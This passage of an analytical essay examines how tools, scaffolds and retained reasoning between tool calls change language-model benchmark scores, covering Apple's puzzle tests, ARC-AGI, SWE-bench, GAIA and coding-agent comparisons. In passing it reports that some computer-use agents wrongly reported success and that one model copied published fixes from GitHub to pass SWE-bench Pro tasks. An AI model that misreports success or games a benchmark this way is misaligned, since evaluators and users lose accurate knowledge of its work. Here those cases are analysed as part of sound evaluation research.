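Apple claims that reliable tool use depends on reliable step-by-step reasoning. Researchers can test this by running one model on the same problems with and without tools. Taken literally, the claim fails this test. On Song and colleagues' nine-disk puzzle and Koplow and colleagues' deepest problems, models that almost always failed without tools almost always succeeded with code. A model needs only a few correct steps to write a short program, even if the computer then performs many steps to run it.

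There is better evidence for a weaker version of the claim, that models which reason well without tools also tend to do well with them. Across the seven models that Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested on competition mathematics, scores with and without code have a correlation of 0.92, or 0.86 excluding GPT-5, the strongest model. Exceptions include o4-mini, which had an unusually large gain from code.

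*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) offers similar evidence from agents that operate a computer through its screen. The researchers gave a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model extra tools that they could call directly, and kept everything else the same. Over 309 tasks, the tools raised the reasoning model's success rate and lowered the other model's. The non-reasoning model used the tools on fewer tasks (10% against 18%) and wrongly reported success more often (33% against 22%). But the reasoning model's success rate also fell in the two kinds of application where it used tools most, partly because of badly specified calls in one of them. The study tested only one model of each kind, so it can't show that the reasoning phase caused the difference.

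So a test without tools may be a fair guide to which models will use tools well, but it is a poor guide to how much they will achieve with them.

### The Chinese room and the integration exam

Apple's researchers cite the Chinese room to show that a model could use tools without understanding. In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a person answers written Chinese questions without knowing the language, by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. The answers look like a fluent speaker's, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

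The Chinese room argument is a poor reason to leave tools out of a test. It applies to anything that works by running a program, and a language model runs a program whether or not it calls an interpreter. If anything, a model most resembles the person in the room in the test where Apple supplied the algorithm and the model had to follow it line by line.

Apple's other comparison is more apt. A student complains about having to integrate by hand when software gives the answer instantly, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. However, such exams usually have short problems and give marks for method. Few teachers would conclude that a student who loses a minus sign on the tenth page doesn't understand calculus. Apple's Tower of Hanoi test was neither short nor marked for method at the sizes where the models collapsed. River Crossing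 with three pairs is a fairer exam question because it takes only 11 crossings, and the reasoning models mostly failed it.

Much of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Apple's researchers use it to cover understanding a problem, searching for a solution and executing it, and a single-pass score falls if any of these fails. A model that writes a program still has to understand the rules, but the interpreter executes the solution. Tools therefore invalidate the test only if the researcher wants to measure execution.

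Researchers differ on how much that matters. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Tal Linzen of New York University and Google says an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. Because Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that reasoning models mostly stitch together patterns from their training data, he wants to study them without supporting software. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses Apple's results as caused by a training quirk in obsolete models, which he says is absent from GPT-5.5 onwards. He may be right about those puzzles, but the article reports no new tests of them, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance on Koplow and colleagues' hardest problems without tools.

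### Competence, performance and auxiliary demands

Psychologists have long had to deal with subjects who fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between what a system knows (*competence*) and what it does when asked to show that knowledge (*performance*). Babies, for example, apparently know something about gravity that their poor motor control hides. They drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface.

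Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that could be because of the shape of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

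In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always shows a lack of competence. One of their examples is a student who can't solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. A reasoning model's written working already serves as its paper, and Millière and Rathkopf count a small token budget among the things that can hide competence. Apple's researchers thus allowed one aid, written working, but excluded another, tools. That choice can be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "reasoning".

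An *auxiliary task demand* is a source of difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, stress that a test with fewer such demands measures the ability more purely but is not necessarily easier. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder without adding an auxiliary demand, whereas word problems also require reading.

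Researchers compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability. In one question, a chair and a coat cost \$13 together, and the chair costs \$10 more than the coat. The coat costs \$1.50, but the tempting answer is \$3. In the more demanding version, the model had to write an answer. In the less demanding version, the researchers checked only whether the model gave \$1.50 a higher probability than \$3. Across four kinds of task, models did worse on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for smaller models and those with less training.

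Researchers have already disagreed about whether language models' failures without a Python interpreter show a lack of reasoning ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe tests of letter analogies, such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or surpassed average human performance on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, so that a different letter came after O, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models do badly without an interpreter. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet, so they may find it easier.

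Giving a model an interpreter might not settle this dispute, because the model could use it to search for the rule as well as to count. Numbering the letters in the prompt would remove only the need to count.

The 255-move puzzle raises the same problem. If a researcher wants to know whether a model can carry out a long procedure, the number of moves is what makes the test hard, and a code interpreter would carry out the procedure for the model. But the number of moves is an auxiliary demand when the question is whether the model understands the puzzle, and a model that understands it can still fail a single-pass test. Apple's researchers wanted to assess both abilities, which a single score can't distinguish.

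### Finding the cause of a failure

A defender of a model could call the cause of any failure auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf answer that a cause is auxiliary if it lies outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. Checking this properly requires looking inside the model, which is difficult, and outsiders can't do it with most commercial models.

A behavioural alternative is to supply a prerequisite and see what changes. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) sets out such a method for models that handle images as well as text. It defines a model's capability at a step $X$ as

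$$\mathrm{Cap}(X;a) = P\big(X=1 \mid do(A=a)\big),$$

where $X=1$ means success and $A$ is the state of the prerequisites. The researcher can leave them to the model, supply them correctly or corrupt them.

In Tower of Hanoi, $X$ could be choosing the next move, and the prerequisite would be knowing the current board. Suppose a model chooses correctly 60% of the time late in a long solution. If supplying the correct board raises this to 99%, most of the model's errors came from losing track of the disks. If accuracy rises only to 62%, most of the errors came from choosing moves badly. Supplying an incorrect board would show how much the model relies on the board it is given.

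Harding and Sharadin discard answers that don't pass their test for an attempt, so a model that gives up on a long list of moves hasn't shown that it lacks the ability. The models Apple tested may have given up on the largest puzzles, where they used fewer tokens. This account has a different difficulty, because if researchers discard most of the failures, the remaining answers provide little evidence about the model's ability. Harding and Sharadin themselves advise caution about ability claims when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of problems.

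*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the habit of excusing human errors as slips while demanding near-perfect scores from models. Many people who understand Tower of Hanoi would make a mistake somewhere if they had to write out 255 moves without a board. Apple's researchers didn't test people on the puzzles, so their results can't show whether the models fell short of a human standard.

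### What tools take away and what they add

Apple's researchers conclude that tools raise benchmark scores without improving reasoning. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) partly supports this. When coding agents received a scratchpad for their thoughts, they mostly wrote down reasoning they also produced without it. A tool for tracking rival explanations of a bug rarely led them to consider more than one. But these tools only store text and don't provide new information or do any computation.

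*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 with and without Python on puzzles where the solver has to infer a rule from examples. The researchers graded both the model's answers and the rules it stated. When the puzzles were images, Python substantially improved both, so a tool can lead a model to better rules. However, the improvement probably came from image-processing software helping the model see what was in the images. When the puzzles were text, extra reasoning effort helped more than Python did.

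Tools can also help more on some tasks than on others. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), o3 with tools scored 89% on difficult rotation problems, while reasoning models without tools scored 48%. In two of the four counting conditions, scores were 30% or lower with or without tools. The scores without tools seem to combine several models, so some of the difference on rotation may be due to the models rather than the tools.

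To use tools, a model has to decide when to call them, write valid commands and interpret the output. These added demands probably explain why ordinary models did worse on small Blocks World puzzles when they had to write a program, and may explain the non-reasoning model's losses on computer tasks. Both results fit Hu and Frank's finding that auxiliary demands hurt weaker models most. Neither a test with tools nor one without them isolates reasoning, but comparing results on the same problems with and without tools can at least show how much of a failure disappears when the interpreter handles execution.

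### Crediting the model with its scaffold's work

The opposite error is to credit a model with work that other software did. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test *sound* if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and *complete* if every output that meets the goal passes. If the goal is to reason through a puzzle, a test with an interpreter may be unsound, because a model can pass by reciting a program. A single-pass test may be incomplete, because one slip can fail a model whose reasoning was otherwise good.

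Software that checks answers can make a weak model look strong. Suppose a model writes a correct proof one time in 20, and a program rejects every faulty one. If the attempts are independent, a system that makes 100 of them will deliver a correct proof with probability $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, even though the model's own success rate is still 5% per attempt. Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute both told Quanta Magazine that guidance and checking by ordinary software is one reason today's systems work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on the theorem-proving tool Lean.

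Researchers can't always say what share of a success belongs to the model. On a 255-move puzzle, for example, the model may fail without the interpreter, and the interpreter does nothing without a program. Researchers can still say that the model wrote the program and the interpreter produced the moves. In the million-move run by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, the researchers supplied the strategy, the model chose moves one at a time, and the software counted votes.

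Harding and Sharadin treat prompts and most other scaffolding as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines a vase. But when a scaffold chains many calls in complex ways, they think the result can sensibly be considered a new model. They admit that the boundary is largely conventional. Still, their distinction makes it reasonable to credit the million-move result to the whole voting system rather than to gpt-4.1-mini.

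### Three targets and the claims they support

An evaluator can reasonably measure what a model does unaided, what a deployed system does, or what the best available configuration can do, but each measurement supports a different claim.

| Target | What the evaluator fixes | Claim after a success | Claim after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model unaided | No tools or outside feedback | The model can do this task by itself, with this prompt and token budget | The model failed by itself, with this prompt and token budget |
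| The deployed system | The tools, scaffold and settings that customers get | The product works on tasks like these, at the measured rate | The product is unreliable on tasks like these |
| The best available configuration | The model; everything else may vary | The model can do this task in the configuration that worked | No configuration that the evaluator tried was enough |

Apple's tests belong in the first row, and they are good evidence that five models, run this way, failed on large puzzles. Some favourable claims also require tests without tools. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Bubeck presents the solution as the model's own reasoning, without a proof checker such as Lean. A success with a proof checker wouldn't support that claim. Outsiders can't fully check Bubeck's claim, because OpenAI published a rewritten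 summary rather than the original reasoning.

When testing a deployed system, the evaluator should use problems like those customers bring and vary only what customers can change, which may be just the prompt. Recitation matters less here because, as Harding and Sharadin point out, a model that has memorised its answers still has a "specific" ability in a setting where no new questions come up. A company that needs only Tower of Hanoi solutions has no reason to care whether the model recited the program or worked it out. But the result applies to the whole product and may not hold after the developer changes the scaffold.

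The best available configuration matters most when a single success would have serious consequences. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in any situation. An evaluator who wants to rule out such an ability can't rely on a single-pass failure, and must also test the model with the tools and scaffolds a capable user would try.

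## Experiments on keeping reasoning between tool calls

Two evaluators can give a model the same tools but use different scaffolds, one that keeps the model's reasoning between tool calls and one that deletes it. A paper could accurately describe either test as "with tools".

### What deletion costs

Suppose a model is playing an unfamiliar game without instructions. After 30 moves, it has worked out that a key opens the blue doors, ruled out two ideas about the goal, and decided to go around the left side of the board. The scaffold then deletes its reasoning but keeps the moves and the resulting boards. The model can probably work out what the key does again. The rejected ideas are harder to recover, because the history doesn't record what the model was testing. If the left and right routes are equally good, nothing on the board favours the left, so the model may turn back halfway.

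Rebuilding all this also takes tokens. If understanding the game takes 1,000 tokens and choosing each move takes another 200, then over 100 moves a model that keeps its reasoning needs about $1{,}000 + 100 \times 200 = 21{,}000$ tokens, while one that starts afresh every time needs $100 \times 1{,}200 = 120{,}000$. The model that starts afresh may also reach different conclusions from one move to the next. If it arrives at the same plan 95% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of sticking to that plan for 20 moves in a row.

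A long run eventually fills the context window, so a scaffold can't always keep everything. It can then delete the oldest messages (*truncation*) or replace them with a summary (*compaction*).

### Two tests that deleted earlier reasoning

MiniMax tested its M2 model by removing the reasoning from earlier turns before each new call. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that keeping the reasoning gave "consistent gains across agentic benchmarks", with the largest on web research and software engineering. The paper gives no scores for this comparison, so readers can't judge how large the gains were or whether chance could explain some of them. Removing the reasoning also put M2 in a situation unlike its fine-tuning examples.

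In *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) at the Harbin Institute of Technology fine-tuned small models to think before each call to a code interpreter. They then compared runs that kept this thinking with runs that passed on only the tool outputs. Keeping the thinking raised scores on all seven benchmarks, six in mathematics and one in science. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 25.8% to 30.0%, a relative gain of 16.3%. The relative gains were 11.6% on AMC 2023 (another mathematics competition), 11.2% on GPQA-Diamond, 9.0% on AIME 2024 and 3.2% on MATH500.

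The AIME 2025 gain amounts to only ten more correct answers out of 240, since the competition has 30 problems and the researchers averaged eight runs. The improvement on all seven benchmarks is better evidence. If keeping the reasoning made no difference and the benchmarks were independent, all seven scores would rise less than 1% of the time.

These runs were also short. The training examples He and colleagues generated averaged about four turns, so the model probably had little earlier reasoning to lose. Reasoning between tool calls mattered more than keeping that reasoning afterward. With its earlier reasoning deleted, the model still scored 25.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 14.2% for a version trained to use tools without thinking.

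He and colleagues also varied how many tokens the model could use for thinking at each step. Accuracy rose with the budget and then levelled off, sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. With a very small budget, the model could do worse than the version without thinking, because its reasoning was shallow or broke off early. An evaluator who chose such a budget might conclude that interleaved thinking is harmful.

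### One model in several ARC-AGI-1 scaffolds

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every cell of the answer must be right. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) ran DeepSeek V3.2 on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The model has a mode for reasoning before it answers, but they switched it off, so any reasoning had to happen in the visible output or in tools the scaffold supplied.

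In their main scaffold, five copies of the model study the examples, and each passes on a summary of about 4,000 tokens. Five more copies read the summaries, and each writes a program to transform the grid. The software runs the programs on the examples, ranks them by how many they get right, and submits the best answers. The program-writers have a "think" tool, which performs no computation but gives them a place to write down their reasoning between other tool calls.

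| Configuration | Answers allowed | Solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no written reasoning | 1 | 15.5% | \$0.002 |
| One call, chain of thought | 1 | 30.0% | \$0.004 |
| Pipeline, program-writers without the think tool | 2 | 51.75% | \$0.17 |
| Pipeline, program-writers with the think tool | 1 | 54.75% | \$0.25 |
| Pipeline, program-writers with the think tool | 2 | 57.5% | \$0.25 |
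| Pipeline that can restart its search for a rule | 2 | 67.25% | \$0.62 |

Testing this model only in a single call could have seriously underestimated what it could do on these puzzles. But the rise from 15.5% to 57.5% has several causes. The pipeline could submit two answers instead of one, and it chose them from five candidate programs. It also cost about 60 times as much per puzzle as the chain-of-thought version. Moghe and Chin chose its settings using the same 400 puzzles, which could inflate the result slightly.

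The think tool provides the cleanest comparison. Removing it lowered the program-writers' score by 5.75 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 9.0. The coding agents in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, by contrast, mostly used a scratchpad to write down reasoning they also produced without one. DeepSeek V3.2 may have needed the tool more because its reasoning mode was switched off. Removing the tool also cut the cost by 32%, and Moghe and Chin acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of a private scratchpad from that of generating more tokens.

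This experiment never deletes reasoning that the model has already written, so it shows the value of reasoning during tool use but not of keeping that reasoning. The version that scored 67.25% comes closer to testing the value of keeping it. In that version, a program-writer whose attempts are failing can request a new search and pass on a list of ideas it has ruled out. Of the 45 puzzles that this version solved and the ordinary pipeline didn't, 31 had a winning run that used this option. The list probably helped, though a second search might have found some of the rules without it.

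DeepSeek V3.2 had general training in reasoning and tool use, but nobody trained it specifically for these scaffolds. In a smaller test with Qwen3-235B on 99 puzzles, the versions ranked in the same order, from 17% in a single call to 55% in the most elaborate version.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC-AGI tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the fixed puzzles with turn-based games whose rules and goal the player must discover by acting. Each action works like a tool call, since the model makes a move and receives a new board. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 environments without instructions, while every leading model scored below 1%.

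The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, it is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right\}.$$

A model that takes ten times as many actions on a level as the human reference player gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. A model could score 63% without failing any games if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the reference player.

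ARC Prize originally used one simple scaffold for every model it ranked. It wanted to measure the model's own intelligence and exclude that of people who had built a system for particular games. A test with Duke University illustrated the problem. With a hand-made scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages.

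OpenAI reran the 25 public games with a scaffold that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. At least on the public games, Sol was better at learning an unfamiliar game than the official result suggested.

The company ran this test on its own model and didn't publish a separate score for each setting, so the size of each effect is unknown. But the settings are general features of its programming interface and contain no knowledge of the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out scaffolds custom-made for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies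 creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and costs clearly.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways and published the results on its launch day, 3 September 2026. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs on the semi-private games at each reasoning-effort setting. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

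| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | \$26,000 | \$17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | \$37,000 | \$18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | \$41,000 | \$19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | \$48,000 | \$19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | \$38,000 | \$21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | \$50,000 | \$23,000 |

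The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best from each harness, but they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the difference is 35.9 points. The effort setting affected scores greatly in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, so a researcher could also draw opposite conclusions about the value of extra reasoning depending on the harness.

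ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve the games and leaves the model to decide what to remember. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should succeed under those conditions. Astra adapted to them by inventing a compact shorthand for its notes, in which a single line could record, for example, its turn number, position, direction and whether it was carrying anything.

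OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as OpenAI's own products, and the company recommends relying on such tests when comparing models. It quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His evidence was that Astra, tested with the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says that Astra is not proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

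Giving every model the same interface may still put some models at a disadvantage. A model that has learned to rely on hidden reasoning loses more when a harness discards that reasoning than a model that usually writes everything in its visible replies. The Standard harness is still the right choice for comparing how well models perform with that interface, but the Provider Adapter result is better evidence of what Astra can do when a customer uses the features OpenAI recommends.

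Mixing the two harnesses is harder to defend. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses. Other companies have also reported large gains with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the official test. The Next Web reports that the model cleared every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia, and Strands Agents claims 99.95% with its own scaffold. These results suggest that large scaffold effects aren't limited to OpenAI's models. But these scaffolds may do much more than preserve reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about which feature caused the gains.

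### Why keeping the reasoning might help

More tokens can improve results, as the thinking budgets in *DeepTool* show, and they may account for some of the gains on ARC-AGI-1. But they are a poor explanation for the gains on ARC-AGI-3, where Sol improved while producing far fewer output tokens. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter, which also cost less at every effort setting.

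Retained information is a better explanation, but it need not be hidden reasoning. With effort set to "none", Astra should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness, so most of that gap must have another cause. The Provider Adapter may have kept more of the past boards, moves and visible remarks, or its summaries may have been more useful than the notes Astra chose to keep.

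Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because, without a hidden reasoning phase, the model wrote more of its thinking in notes that the harness preserved. ARC Prize could test this by comparing the notes from the two settings.

Keeping earlier reasoning might also improve results because it matches how the models were trained. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning kept and long conversations summarized, as in its products. The models that MiniMax and the Harbin researchers tested had also learned from runs that included earlier reasoning. In all these tests, deleting the reasoning therefore both removed information and put the models in less familiar conditions.

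Training for a format can make a large difference to a model's scores. He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.9% on MATH500 without tools but only 18.0% in a tool-using version, apparently without their additional training. After training, their model scored 70.4% with tools and interleaved thinking, and 84.7% after reinforcement learning. Some of this improvement could come from training on mathematics rather than on the format.

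Researchers could test whether deleting a model's earlier reasoning hurts performance because the model loses information or because it wasn't trained under that condition. They could train one copy of a model with its earlier reasoning kept and another with it deleted, then test each copy under both conditions. If the copy trained with deletion learned to write good notes and did nearly as well as the other copy, that would suggest that much of the loss in the other tests came from unfamiliar conditions. If it still fell well behind on long tasks, the missing reasoning would be the more likely cause.

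## Comparisons of one model across several scaffolds

Most coding agents give a model a command line, show it the result of each command and let it try again after an error. They differ in details such as how many tools they offer, when they cut off a slow command, and whether they ask the model to plan first or check its work. Researchers who ran one model in several scaffolds, all with tools, have reported gaps between scaffolds ranging from less than one percentage point to almost 48.

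### Large gaps on software benchmarks

In the SWE-bench tests, an agent tries to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and hidden tests grade its changes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published results in which only the scaffold changed. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in SEAL, a standard scaffold for comparing models, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The company Morph published these figures on a leaderboard. If both runs covered all 731 public tasks, the 9.5-point gap has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

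Zhang and colleagues cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that the scaffold could change scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On a smaller version of that benchmark, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard recorded 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for software tasks, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. With the same change, GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points.

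Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold is "often a stronger determinant of agent performance than the model it wraps". They point out that six leading models in SEAL scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a range about half as wide as the gap between Opus 4.5's two scores. But models chosen because they lead will have similar scores, and a list that included weaker ones would have a much wider range. They limit their claim to models of comparable ability, which makes it more defensible but also makes the scaffold's effect more likely to exceed the model's.

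Both benchmarks also have serious faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Often the hidden tests required something missing from the instructions, or a fault in the grading software could decide the result. OpenAI has stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified. Studies of SWE-bench, the larger collection from which Verified comes, found that weak tests let some inadequate fixes pass.

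Such faults can favour one scaffold over another. The old grader for SWE-bench Pro could reject a correct fix if the agent had also edited certain test files, so a scaffold that encouraged such edits would score lower. An agent with internet access could also look up the answer. One leading model copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes remained after Dan and colleagues blocked the site. These problems may account for some of the gap between Opus 4.5's scores, but the leaderboard figures don't show how much.

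### A controlled comparison on GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, which have to search the web, read files and combine what they find into a short answer. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, three times each, and registered his predictions in advance. The scaffolds were:

- **ReAct**, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
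- **Planner–actor–rater**, in which the same model breaks the task into parts, carries them out and reviews the result in three separate roles.
- **Planner-then-executor**, in which the model writes a plan without tools, then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools.

The table gives accuracy on the 86 harder questions (Level 2).

| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner-then-executor |
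|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest in ReAct, Opus in planner–actor–rater and Gemini in planner-then-executor. Opus's scores differed by 28 points between scaffolds, the largest gap in the experiment. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true only on the 53 easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

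The 28-point gap is uncertain because errors from Anthropic's servers ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs in the planner–actor–rater scaffold, but none in ReAct. The table leaves those runs out. If they count as failures, Opus's score in that scaffold falls to 69.8%, the gap shrinks to 14 points and GPT-5.5 takes first place. If they count as successes, the gap grows to 31 points. The errors occurred when the model fetched web pages, so the missing runs may have involved harder questions than average. If so, leaving them out overstates the gap.

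ReAct differed from the other two scaffolds in its tools as well as its structure. It used an interactive web browser, while the other two used a search tool and a text editor. Some of Opus's improvement could therefore come from better tools.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so they give the cleanest comparison. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 scored about the same in both, with differences of 1 to 4 points that chance could explain. The better structure differed between Haiku, which scored 26 points higher with the rater, and Gemini, which scored 11 points higher without it.

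Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes to control costs. Both planning scaffolds prompt the model to do some of the thinking it would normally do in a reasoning phase, so they may have helped more than they would have with reasoning on. A think tool helped DeepSeek V3.2 on ARC-AGI-1 under similar conditions. The GAIA results show that scaffolds can greatly affect how these models perform, but the effect may be smaller when the same models run with reasoning on.

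### Small gaps among coding agents

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three widely used open-source scaffolds: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. They gave Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 the same 50 command-line tasks in each. Qwen solved 48% to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax 38% to 46%, so the largest gap for one model was 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. (The paper's own counts of solved tasks give slightly larger gaps, of 4 points for Qwen and 10 for MiniMax.)

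Reported token use differed far more. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But this ratio may reflect how tokens were counted as much as how the agents behaved. The figures imply roughly 700 tokens per turn for Qwen in Goose, compared with about 26,000 in OpenCode. An agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, and 700 tokens seems too few for that. Goose may have left the repeated text out of its total. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap.

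The scaffolds also failed in different ways, despite their similar pass rates. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. On the eight tasks that required writing something from scratch, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 11 of 16 runs (69%) and the other two in 6 of 16 each (38%). With so few runs, this only hints that different scaffolds suit different tasks.

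In a much larger test, Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro and ran three models on the 642 remaining tasks, with each model at its highest reasoning setting. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap |
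|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

Differences between tasks explained 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded. Differences between models explained 2.65%, differences between scaffolds 0.29%, and the interaction of the two 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation from run to run on particular tasks.

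These small shares are easier to interpret as standard deviations in percentage points. The average success rate $p$ was 93.9%, so the total variance was $p(1-p) \approx 0.057$, and the scaffold's standard deviation was

$$\sqrt{0.0029 \times 0.057} \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 points. The same calculation gives 3.9 points for models and 1.4 for the interaction. Model choice therefore mattered about three times as much as scaffold choice, not nine times as the variance shares might suggest.

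Most of the difference between the models comes from Inkling, which was clearly weaker. Averaged over the three scaffolds, the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 differed by only 0.9 points, less than the gap between Kimi K3's scores in its best and worst scaffolds. A small difference between these two models' scores would therefore be little help in choosing between them, especially if they had run in different scaffolds.

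### Running the same test twice

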